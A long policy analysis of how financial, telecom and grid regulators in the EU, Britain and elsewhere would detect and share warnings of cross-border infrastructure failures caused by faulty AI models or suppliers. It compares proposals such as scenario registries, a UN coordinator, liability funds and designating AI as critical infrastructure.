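DORA also lets authorities supervise some suppliers directly. The three European financial authorities jointly designate the critical third-party providers, and one of the three becomes lead overseer for each provider. The overseer's teams include staff from national supervisors, so officials from different countries can examine the same cloud provider together. The overseer can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. The provider then has 60 days to explain whether it will follow the recommendations. The overseer can fine a provider for withholding information, but can't force it to accept a recommendation. As a last resort, national authorities can make their own banks stop using the service.

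The list of November 2025 includes Microsoft's Irish subsidiary but no company whose main business is developing AI models. The Danish supplier would be far too small to be listed. A model shared by three banks matters a great deal to those banks but little to the European financial system, so its supplier would probably never be listed.

Britain set up its own regime on 1 January 2025. It differs from the EU's in one important way:

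| | EU | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates suppliers | The three European financial authorities | The Treasury |
| Companies designated | 19 in November 2025 | None by January 2026 |
| Who reports a supplier's failure | The financial firms it affects | The supplier itself, to regulators and affected customers, as well as the firms |

The British rule would fix the problem in the hypothetical incident, where only the supplier knew that several countries had the same fault, but it binds only designated suppliers. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Treasury for not designating any and asked it to name the important AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. The same month, the European authorities and the British regulators signed a memorandum of understanding on sharing information about these suppliers.

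Microsoft's outage of November 2026 was the first failure of a designated supplier on that worldwide scale since the EU published its list. The EU overseers could ask for Microsoft's full reviews, check why the division into regions had not stopped the cascade, and recommend a date for separating email from Teams. The public record is a poor guide to what they have done, because DORA binds them to professional secrecy and any examination would still have been in its early stages three weeks after the outage. British regulators could question the banks that lost their email, but they could use their new powers over Microsoft only if the Treasury had designated it.

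### Common formats and guidance beyond the EU

The Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators from the largest economies, published a common reporting format called FIRE in April 2025. It defines standard items of information, such as when an incident began and which services it affected, in a form that computers can read. A bank operating in six countries could fill in one set of answers, and supervisors could compare reports without converting them from different formats. Countries adopt the format voluntarily, and those that do aren't obliged to send the reports to each other.

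The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a common framework for reporting AI incidents in February 2025, with 29 criteria, of which seven are mandatory. It applies to AI in any sector. Its definitions, which the Commission's draft guidance reproduces, distinguish three levels:

- An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm.
- An AI incident has caused harm, including any disruption of critical infrastructure.
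- A serious AI incident includes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

The invented failure would probably count as an AI incident under this definition, because many payments failed. The EU's reporting duty uses only the highest level. The OECD also runs a monitor of AI incidents, which relies mainly on news reports. The Danish filter would appear there only if a journalist wrote about the refused payments and knew that a trained model had caused them.

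In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment such as pumps and switchgear. They advise operators to find out where suppliers have built AI into their products, make sure people can take over, and include AI failures in their incident response plans. The guidance is probably the most directly useful advice for a control room, because it prepares operators for wrong outputs. It is only advice, and operators don't have to report whether they follow it.

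Some countries require much faster reports than the EU does. If a bank in Singapore had used the Danish filter, it would have had to tell the Monetary Authority of Singapore within an hour of discovering a severe incident, and explain the cause within 14 days. American banks have 36 hours to notify their federal regulator, and their technology suppliers must warn the banks affected as soon as possible about disruptions likely to last four hours or more. In the invented incident, Singapore's authority could have known about the problem seven hours before the Bank of Spain, but it would have had no duty to tell Spain or Denmark.

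The ASEAN Regional Computer Emergency Response Team, based in Singapore, opened in October 2024 to help South-East Asian countries' national teams exchange information and coordinate their responses. Like the EU's network of response teams, it has no power over companies. Its members' laws also differ much more than those of EU countries.

### Near misses, confidentiality and countries left out

DORA's reporting form classifies causes as malicious actions, process failures, system failures, human errors or external events, with no category for a trained model. PayPal's 2025 failure would fit under human error whether the update had broken a rule-based system or a machine-learning model. DORA's register of suppliers sorts contracts by type of service, such as software licences or cloud computing, and doesn't identify which ones involve AI. Supervisors could search both for a supplier's name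 but not for a model. NIS2 doesn't require operators to mention AI either. Only the AI Act form is designed around AI, and few infrastructure failures seem likely to require it.

Near misses are even less visible. Suppose the Danish company had tried its new version on one small customer, seen the refusals and withdrawn it within ten minutes. Knowing about this would have been useful to other suppliers, which may train their models on similar data, but nobody would have had to report it. NIS2 lets operators report near misses voluntarily, and national authorities include anonymous totals in the summaries they send ENISA every three months. DORA lets financial firms voluntarily report significant cyber threats, but a faulty update doesn't count as one. The AI Act doesn't require anyone to report an incident that isn't serious.

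Reporting goes further in aviation, where EU law requires pilots, controllers and engineers to report events that could have endangered an aircraft, protects those who report in good faith, and collects the reports in a European database. This creates a record even when a controller notices a wrong route before any harm occurs. The system depends on a culture in which people expect to learn from a report and not to lose their jobs over it, and it took decades to develop. By contrast, a bank that reported every unusual score from its fraud filter would mainly worry about its customers and competitors finding out.

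Authorities may be unable to share even a complete report freely. National authorities that warn other EU countries under NIS2 must protect the company's security and commercial interests, and no country has to share information if that would harm its national security. Response teams mark their messages with colours that show who may read them, and a red message is only for the people who receive it. Financial supervisors can pass confidential information to authorities outside the EU only if those authorities offer comparable secrecy. Most of these limits have good reasons, because a detailed account of how a filter failed would help criminals. But a warning that gave only the supplier's name, product, version and time of the fault would reveal little, and would have been enough for the Polish bank.

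Many countries that share infrastructure with the EU are outside its reporting arrangements. Britain left them after Brexit, and its response team can take part in the EU network only when invited. Switzerland requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks within 24 hours, but the rule doesn't cover an AI model that fails without being attacked. Türkiye's power grid runs in sync with continental Europe's, but Türkiye is not part of EU-CyCLONe. Greenland is outside the EU even though Denmark is a member, so NIS2 would not require a Spanish authority to warn Greenland if it learned that a link to Greenland's phones had failed.

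Morocco depends on Spain for many of its web services and buys electricity across the Strait of Gibraltar, but it does not belong to the EU, the OECD or the Financial Stability Board. Its response team can still exchange messages with foreign counterparts, and its central bank can make agreements with individual supervisors. But if the Danish company's fourth customer were a bank in Casablanca, no EU law would require anyone in Denmark, Spain, Poland or Greece to tell Morocco's authorities about the failure.

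## Proposals for coordinated monitoring

The bank in Casablanca would have to rely on a foreign authority volunteering a warning, because no international body is responsible for passing one on. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that nobody coordinates the international response to AI incidents and that countries share no reporting protocol. Other fields have had such arrangements for decades, and *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) refers to two. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a country to give immediate notice of an accident that could spread radiation abroad, and the International Health Regulations are a binding framework for public health emergencies.

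The Soviet Union admitted the Chernobyl explosion of April 1986 only after Swedish instruments detected the radiation. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. A faulty AI model leaves neighbouring countries nothing comparable to measure. They see refused payments or power shortfalls, which could have dozens of causes. A duty to notify would therefore matter more for AI than for reactors, but violations would be harder to detect.

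Proposals to fill the gap range from maps that governments draw up before a failure to funds that pay victims afterwards. A rough test of each proposal is whether, in past failures, it would have brought an earlier warning, faster containment or only a better inquiry.

### Maps and stress tests

Pendleton and colleagues at Carnegie want governments and operators to build resilience into AI systems now, because removing a badly chosen model will cost far more once a utility's other systems depend on it. They point to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their equipment to the internet and acquired security problems that they still have. They argue that current investment in AI can cover the extra expense, but only for a limited time. Their recommendations are for American federal and state governments, companies and non-governmental bodies, though they expect other countries to find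 them useful. Any monitoring would therefore presumably report to American agencies and depend on those agencies' powers.

Kolasky's practical proposal in *From Code to Concrete* is to map, harden and stress-test the systems that make AI possible. He works for Exiger, which sells supply-chain risk services, so he has a commercial interest in mapping.

A good map of dependencies would have helped in the Amazon outage of October 2025. It would have shown British banks that some account functions depended on Amazon's systems in Virginia even when the banks' own machines were in Europe, and they could have prepared for losing those functions. But if the map had been held in Washington, someone would have had to share the relevant parts with London.

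Stress tests might have prevented the Microsoft outage. Engineers who simulated a busy American afternoon on the type of server actually in use, with 14% of the capacity missing and Teams moved to the shared gateway, would very likely have hit the July defect. But they would have had to think of that combination. If 50 things can go wrong, there are 1,225 pairs of faults and 19,600 sets of three. Testing every set of three would take more than two years at an hour per test, so testers have to choose, and they tend to choose failures that have happened before.

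*When digital systems fail* (2026), a report by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms, with the UN's disaster-risk office and the Paris university Sciences Po, makes a broader case. It covers accidents such as solar storms and heatwaves, which its contributors think get too little attention compared with cyberattacks. In a hypothetical heatwave, data centres report trouble with cooling, demand reaches 97% of the grid's capacity, and the grid operator cuts power to some districts for 8 to 12 minutes at a time. Each event stays below its own operator's alarm threshold, so nobody declares an emergency or calls the other sectors.

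In 2025, German banks missed a large number of bad debits spread across many customers because their checks looked for oddities in one customer's payments at a time. One report estimates that knock-on effects cause up to 89% of digital disruptions from natural hazards, but this figure is a poor guide to disruptions caused by faulty software.

At a session in July, participants recommended that countries map their critical dependencies, run stress tests across sectors and borders, name crisis coordinators, and set decision thresholds in advance. ITU's summary also mentions the danger of misidentifying the cause of a failure, as Cloudflare's engineers did when they suspected an attack. ITU raised the subject at the first Global Digital Resilience Forum, in Dubai, at the end of November. ITU's deputy head, Tomas Lamanauskas, warned in Euronews' *Outages and digital pandemics* (2026) that another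 crisis is certain to come.

ITU can bring governments together and run drills, but it cannot give orders to operators, and its secretariat sent the report to the ITU Council for information only. National governments would hold the maps and pay for them. To justify the spending, the July summary estimates that a one-day worldwide internet outage would cause about $29 billion in direct losses, though no outage so far has come close to that. Many governments could build on their emergency telecoms plans, which 83% of countries had by 2023 but test unevenly.

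A map of cross-border dependencies would have helped Greenland in April 2025. It would not have kept the equipment in Spain running, but the phone company could have arranged a second route for its three remote towns, or at least known whom to call. Portugal might also have benefited from a joint stress test that included a voltage rise in southern Spain, which would have shown how little margin Spain's voltage limit left. However, standard studies at the time ignored the relays inside power plants, and a stress test that did the same would have been falsely reassuring.

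### If-then plans filed in advance

A map shows who depends on whom, but not what each of them will do in a crisis. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes that AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies exchange those intentions beforehand, through a Scenario Response Registry:

1. An independent panel with rotating members writes a library of scenarios.
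2. Each organisation files an "if-then" plan, which gives the threshold that would make it act, the action, and the money or staff it has set aside.
3. A public authority compares the plans, looks for gaps and overlaps, and suggests changes.
4. Drills and real incidents feed back into the scenarios.

The registry would collect plans rather than live data. Many people could read the scenarios, but only the authority and the organisations concerned would see the answers. The authority would rely mostly on incentives. Organisations with good plans could get lighter regulation, access to publicly funded computers or a better chance at government contracts. They might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

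Mengesha justifies this with experiments in which players must jointly invest enough to avoid a disaster. When players are unsure where the danger point lies, they stop contributing because each expects the others to hold back, even if all would prefer to cooperate. Publishing everyone's plans should ease the fear that others won't contribute.

PayPal's failure shows what such an exchange could find. One bank's plan might have read "if a large collector sends suspicious debits, refuse them all", and PayPal's might have read "if a bank refuses a debit, treat the customer as short of money and try again". Comparing the two would have shown that when the bank refused debits as a precaution, PayPal would wrongly treat its customers as owing money. Correcting that beforehand would have limited the harm to customers and merchants, although the banks would not have noticed the bad debits any sooner.

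The Spanish blackout shows the risk of relying too heavily on filed plans. Spanish and French operators followed a shared if-then protocol for power swings. The swings died down, but the protocol also raised the voltage. A registry might have exposed that conflict if one of its scenarios had combined power swings with high voltage. Otherwise, the registry would have made a harmful response more automatic, and a bond would have penalized an operator who sensibly departed from the protocol. Bonds also give companies a reason to set triggers so high that they never have to act.

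Mengesha does not give the registry's cost. If 300 organisations each answer 20 scenarios and every answer takes five working days, the work would take 30,000 days, or about 136 person-years. At €100,000 per person-year, that is roughly €13.6 million, plus the cost of the authority and regular updates. The British air traffic failure of 2023 cost at least £75 million, so the registry could pay for itself by preventing or shortening a few failures, but it is uncertain whether it would.

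### A UN coordinator and the question of triggers

The legal scholar Truby proposes in *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* that governments agree on what counts as an AI emergency and who takes charge. Truby reserves the term for rare events in which AI threatens severe cross-border harm that no country could handle alone, whether because the AI malfunctions or because of how people build or use it. AI's involvement would only need to be suspected, because the first signs would probably look like an ordinary outage.

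Under Truby's plan, governments would agree on triggers and a severity scale, and a global coordinator at the UN would bring them together with technical experts, police and disaster specialists. Reporting systems would let countries and companies exchange essential information within minutes. Every country would run a 24-hour contact point, and messages would also travel by radio in case digital channels failed. The plan lists containment measures, such as slowing risky AI services or returning infrastructure to manual control. Truby wants to connect existing institutions instead of founding a "global super agency". This keeps the cost down but leaves the coordinator with little power beyond convening people, and governments would still decide whether to slow a service.

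The triggers are hard to write. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, drew up eight criteria for an international response and applied them to ten AI incidents. Five qualified for escalation, two for an alert and three for neither. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events in which AI clearly played a part. Harms that built up from many small ones qualified only because one criterion combined incidents with the same root cause. That criterion would suit the hypothetical Danish fraud filter, where the Polish and Greek failures were each too small to attract much attention.

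The first criterion is that AI was a cause. An official applying it would probably have discarded the blackouts of 2003, 2006 and 2025, the British flight-plan failure and Microsoft's outage before considering how many people they harmed. The official could not have decided PayPal's case, because nobody outside the company has established what failed. Truby's allowance for suspected AI involvement helps during the first few hours, and Microsoft's outage might have qualified until the company denied that AI was involved. But that outage might have failed the severity test anyway, because most of the harm was lost email.

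A better trigger for infrastructure would depend at first on whether several countries have the same fault at the same supplier, regardless of whether AI was involved. It would then work whether the cause was a trained model, a faulty rule or a frozen computer. The coordinator would also need access to the relevant information. Gomez and Machado similarly say in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that triggers work only if it is clear who has which data at each stage of an incident.

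In the cases so far, a coordinator would mostly have improved communication during the failure. When Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were withdrawn, it could have asked Washington for a transition period for foreign operators, but not insisted on one. Spain's power grid would have collapsed before a coordinator could respond.

Politics may delay a UN role for years. *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks, Urge Global Standards* (Swartz, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for global safety standards, putting them at odds with President Trump, who opposes regulation. Two months later the UN Secretary-General called for a framework for managing AI risks within a year. Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to *UN chief calls for AI risk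 management framework within a year* (The Express Tribune, 2026). None of these steps would by itself provide a warning during an outage.

Chatham House (2026), a British think tank, finds that most AI governance so far goes no further than transparency, risk classification or voluntary restraint. It argues that existing international organisations could do more within their current mandates, without a new treaty. The Financial Stability Board could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks involving AI, and the UN's office for digital technology could write protocols for incidents that cross borders. This looks more achievable than Truby's full plan. It would still leave out smaller failures, since a few days of rejected PayPal payments would not have worried a body that watches for global financial crises.

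### Compensation across borders

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, starts from what happens after the damage. A customer in one country may suffer from a system that a company in a second country built on a model from a third, and the courts may disagree about whose law applies. Tran looks to nuclear power, vaccines, finance and environmental law for ways of paying people who had nothing to do with the system that harmed them:

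- Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its system causes even if it took every reasonable care.
- Channelling puts the liability on one party, as nuclear law does with the operator of a reactor, so that victims know whom to sue.
- A pooled fund collects money from many companies and pays victims from it.

Tran chooses not to design an institution because countries that see AI as a race have little reason to accept binding liability. It is also harder to justify using public money to insure a private company's fraud filter than to help pay for vaccine injuries, which governments did because vaccination protects everyone.

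Strict liability would have changed who paid for these failures, but it would not have warned anyone or contained anything on the day. Airlines bore most of the cost of the British air traffic failure, while in the PayPal case the company decided what to give its customers. Strict liability would give a supplier a reason to consider foreign victims before a failure, which the German banks lacked when they blocked payments at other people's expense. It might also improve inquiries, because claimants' lawyers would ask for records that regulators have no right to see.

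A fund reserved for AI failures would again face the problem of proving cause. Strict liability spares victims from proving carelessness, but they still have to show which system harmed them, and in PayPal's case even the banks could not say whether a trained model was involved. A fund that covered any failure of a critical supplier would avoid the question of whether AI was involved.

Pooling works best when losses are independent. If 40 suppliers each face a €50 million claim once in 20 years, a shared fund would face about two claims a year and need about €100 million annually, or €2.5 million from each supplier. If all 40 sell products built on one model and it fails, they could face €2 billion in claims in the same week. If such a failure happened once in 20 years, the average yearly cost would be the same, but the fund would need 20 times its annual income in reserve, or government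 backing.

### Designating AI as critical infrastructure

A government can also act alone. In August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, asked the US President to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector. ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* includes model developers, data centres, chip makers and the platforms that deliver AI in the sector. Designation would give them a lead agency, channels for sharing information about threats, and a map of important assets. ARI also wants Congress to fund more federal staff and research, and to let the executive set minimum security standards.

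SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) notes that the group behind the report wants the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to lead, but that the Commerce and Treasury departments already have large roles in AI policy. A dispute between departments could delay the work. The federal government and the companies that had to meet the new standards would bear the cost.

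The United States has long counted information technology, communications and energy among its critical sectors, but this did not prevent outages at Cloudflare, Amazon and Microsoft. Designation supports regular meetings and the exchange of warnings about attackers, but it would not have revealed that a feature file was too long. It could also make things worse for foreign users. During the June withdrawal, American infrastructure operators got Mythos 5 back first, and an official map of domestic dependencies would make that kind of priority easier to apply.

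Two other American proposals are closer to operations. OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report from November 2026, makes 18 recommendations for making the resilience of physical operations a central aim of AI security policy, based on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. It is mainly about attackers who use AI, so it would do little about faulty updates. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that AI providers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, by emergency phone line if necessary, and that the agency then coordinate containment. This follows the practice for American nuclear plants.

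If Denmark had such a rule, the supplier of the hypothetical filter would have had to report the fault itself, which EU law does not clearly require. But the fault lasted seven hours, so a report filed at the deadline would have arrived too late to help contain it. Denmark would also need a second rule requiring the agency to tell its foreign counterparts, or the warning would not reach them.

China is extending its emergency system to AI. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes a framework with four phases (prevention, warning, response and recovery) and says that the mechanisms for the first two are still under development. Like the American proposals, the framework would organise one country's response. Most of the practical work probably has to happen at the national level, since national authorities have the staff, powers and contacts.

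### Secrecy, sovereignty and false alarms

A complete map of dependencies would help saboteurs by showing them, for example, which building in Spain keeps three Greenlandic towns connected. Companies also have reason to object, because a list of their suppliers and weak points would interest competitors. Mengesha's restricted access addresses part of this objection, but a file is more likely to leak when more people can read it.

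Authorities could check for shared suppliers without anyone holding a complete map of who uses whom. Each would keep its own list of which operators use which suppliers, and a small centre would ask them about one supplier at a time. If the Bank of Spain reported trouble with a Danish supplier, for example, the centre would ask authorities in the other countries whether anyone they supervise uses it, and each would answer yes or no. If the Polish supervisor answered yes, it could then phone the bank that uses the supplier. Lists of direct suppliers would miss hidden links, such as a maintenance tool that runs on another company's model.

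Sovereignty is a harder objection, because a government may not want foreigners to learn that its grid or its banks are in trouble. One speaker at a UN meeting on AI suggested aiming for minimum practical compatibility in areas such as terminology, risk classification and incident reporting, while each country keeps its own legal priorities and timetable. That would let authorities understand each other's reports but would not make them send any, and the country at fault has the strongest reason to keep quiet. Supervisors in the affected countries would therefore need some way to share information without that country's participation.

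More reports also mean more work, and a small operator in trouble needs its engineers to fix the problem rather than fill in forms. The first report could therefore ask only for the supplier, product, version and time, which would fit in a text message. The full account can wait until the service is back.

Coincidences could easily overwhelm a centre that received such messages. Suppose 27 countries report every unexplained fault at a payment firm, and each has one under way during 2% of all hours. Even if the faults are unrelated, three or more countries will have one at the same time for about 143 hours a year. People would soon learn to ignore an alarm that went off every two or three days. If the reports also named the supplier involved, and there were 20 equally common suppliers, three or more countries would have unrelated faults at the same supplier at the same time for only about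 one hour every two years.

The actual figure would be higher, because faults cluster around holidays and software releases. The comparison still shows that money should go to finding out who uses which supplier, because that knowledge makes an alarm far more reliable. Without it, faster reporting mostly produces more false alarms.

A joint centre also has to keep working during the emergency it is meant to manage. Payne Institute's *Managing the AI Future* warns that oversight which looks sound on paper relies on steady capacity, reliable infrastructure and working administrative chains, which are often the first things to weaken under stress. A centre that ran on Microsoft 365 would have lost its email on 12 November 2026, as some of the authorities it was supposed to inform did. Some channel like Truby's radio is therefore essential.

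### Measures that need no shared view

Many failures move too fast for any authority, however well informed. Engineers can still stop them with safeguards inside a single company, which raise none of the objections about secrecy or sovereignty. The time available and the likely benefit differ a great deal between the cases:

| Failure | Time to act before the main harm | Local measure | What a shared view could have added |
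|---|---|---|---|
| North America, 2003 | About an hour after the first line failed | Alarms that staff test with fake faults | A joint picture of Ohio's lines, and someone able to order a cut in demand |
| Ems, 2006 | About three hours after the late notice | A check with the neighbour's correct settings | A calculation covering both grids |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | 24 seconds | Solar plants and reactors that respond to voltage automatically | A comparison of voltage limits and relay settings, months earlier |
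| PayPal, 2025 | A weekend | Holding debits when the filter stops | A warning between banks before Monday |
| Cloudflare, 2025 | Minutes | Staged updates and a recent good file | Very little |
| Microsoft, 2026 | About 15 hours | A limit on each server's load | Very little, because only Microsoft could see the failing servers |

In the four most recent failures, local measures would have done more than a joint centre, often for less money. It therefore makes sense for governments to press for local measures first, and companies can adopt them without a foreign partner's permission. The two older blackouts are different because the danger lay on lines between companies, and neither side could judge it alone. Europe's regional centres now make that kind of check for the grid, but banking and telecoms have no equivalent.

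A single operator can't ensure supplier diversity on its own. A bank in Madrid that buys its main fraud filter from one company and its backup from another is protected against a fault at the first, unless most other banks have made the same two choices and the backup supplier runs out of capacity. Each bank sees only its own contracts, so only a supervisor that can compare them across firms, and ideally across countries, would notice how little diversity there is.

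Isolation points stop a cascade at the border, as the relays between Spain and France did in 2025. But Portugal's grid connects to the rest of Europe only through Spain, so cutting that link early would have left Portugal with only the generation it had running. It would also have needed a reason to cut the link within seconds, when none of its own generators had yet disconnected. A relay can cut a link based on local measurements, but the engineers who set it need to know what the neighbour's equipment will do. They need that information when they design the system, so governments have years to arrange the exchange.

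Manual fallback works everywhere in principle, whatever has failed and whoever made it, but it is slow. In the British air traffic failure, it kept flights safe but could handle few aircraft. In ITU's solar-storm scenario, even a slow fallback is missing, because hospital staff who have only ever used electronic records can't find patients' information and bank branches have no cash. Pilots are better prepared because they take special courses to maintain their ability to fly without satellite navigation. Control rooms could rehearse in the same way by switching off their AI tools for an afternoon.

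Some fallback resources are scarce worldwide, and local rehearsals cannot supply them. In the same scenario, the storm destroys large transformers, which come from a few factories and take 12 to 18 months to replace. There is no strategic reserve and no agreed protocol for coordinating the recovery. Countries would have to agree beforehand on how to share spare parts and specialists, or they would compete for them during the blackout.
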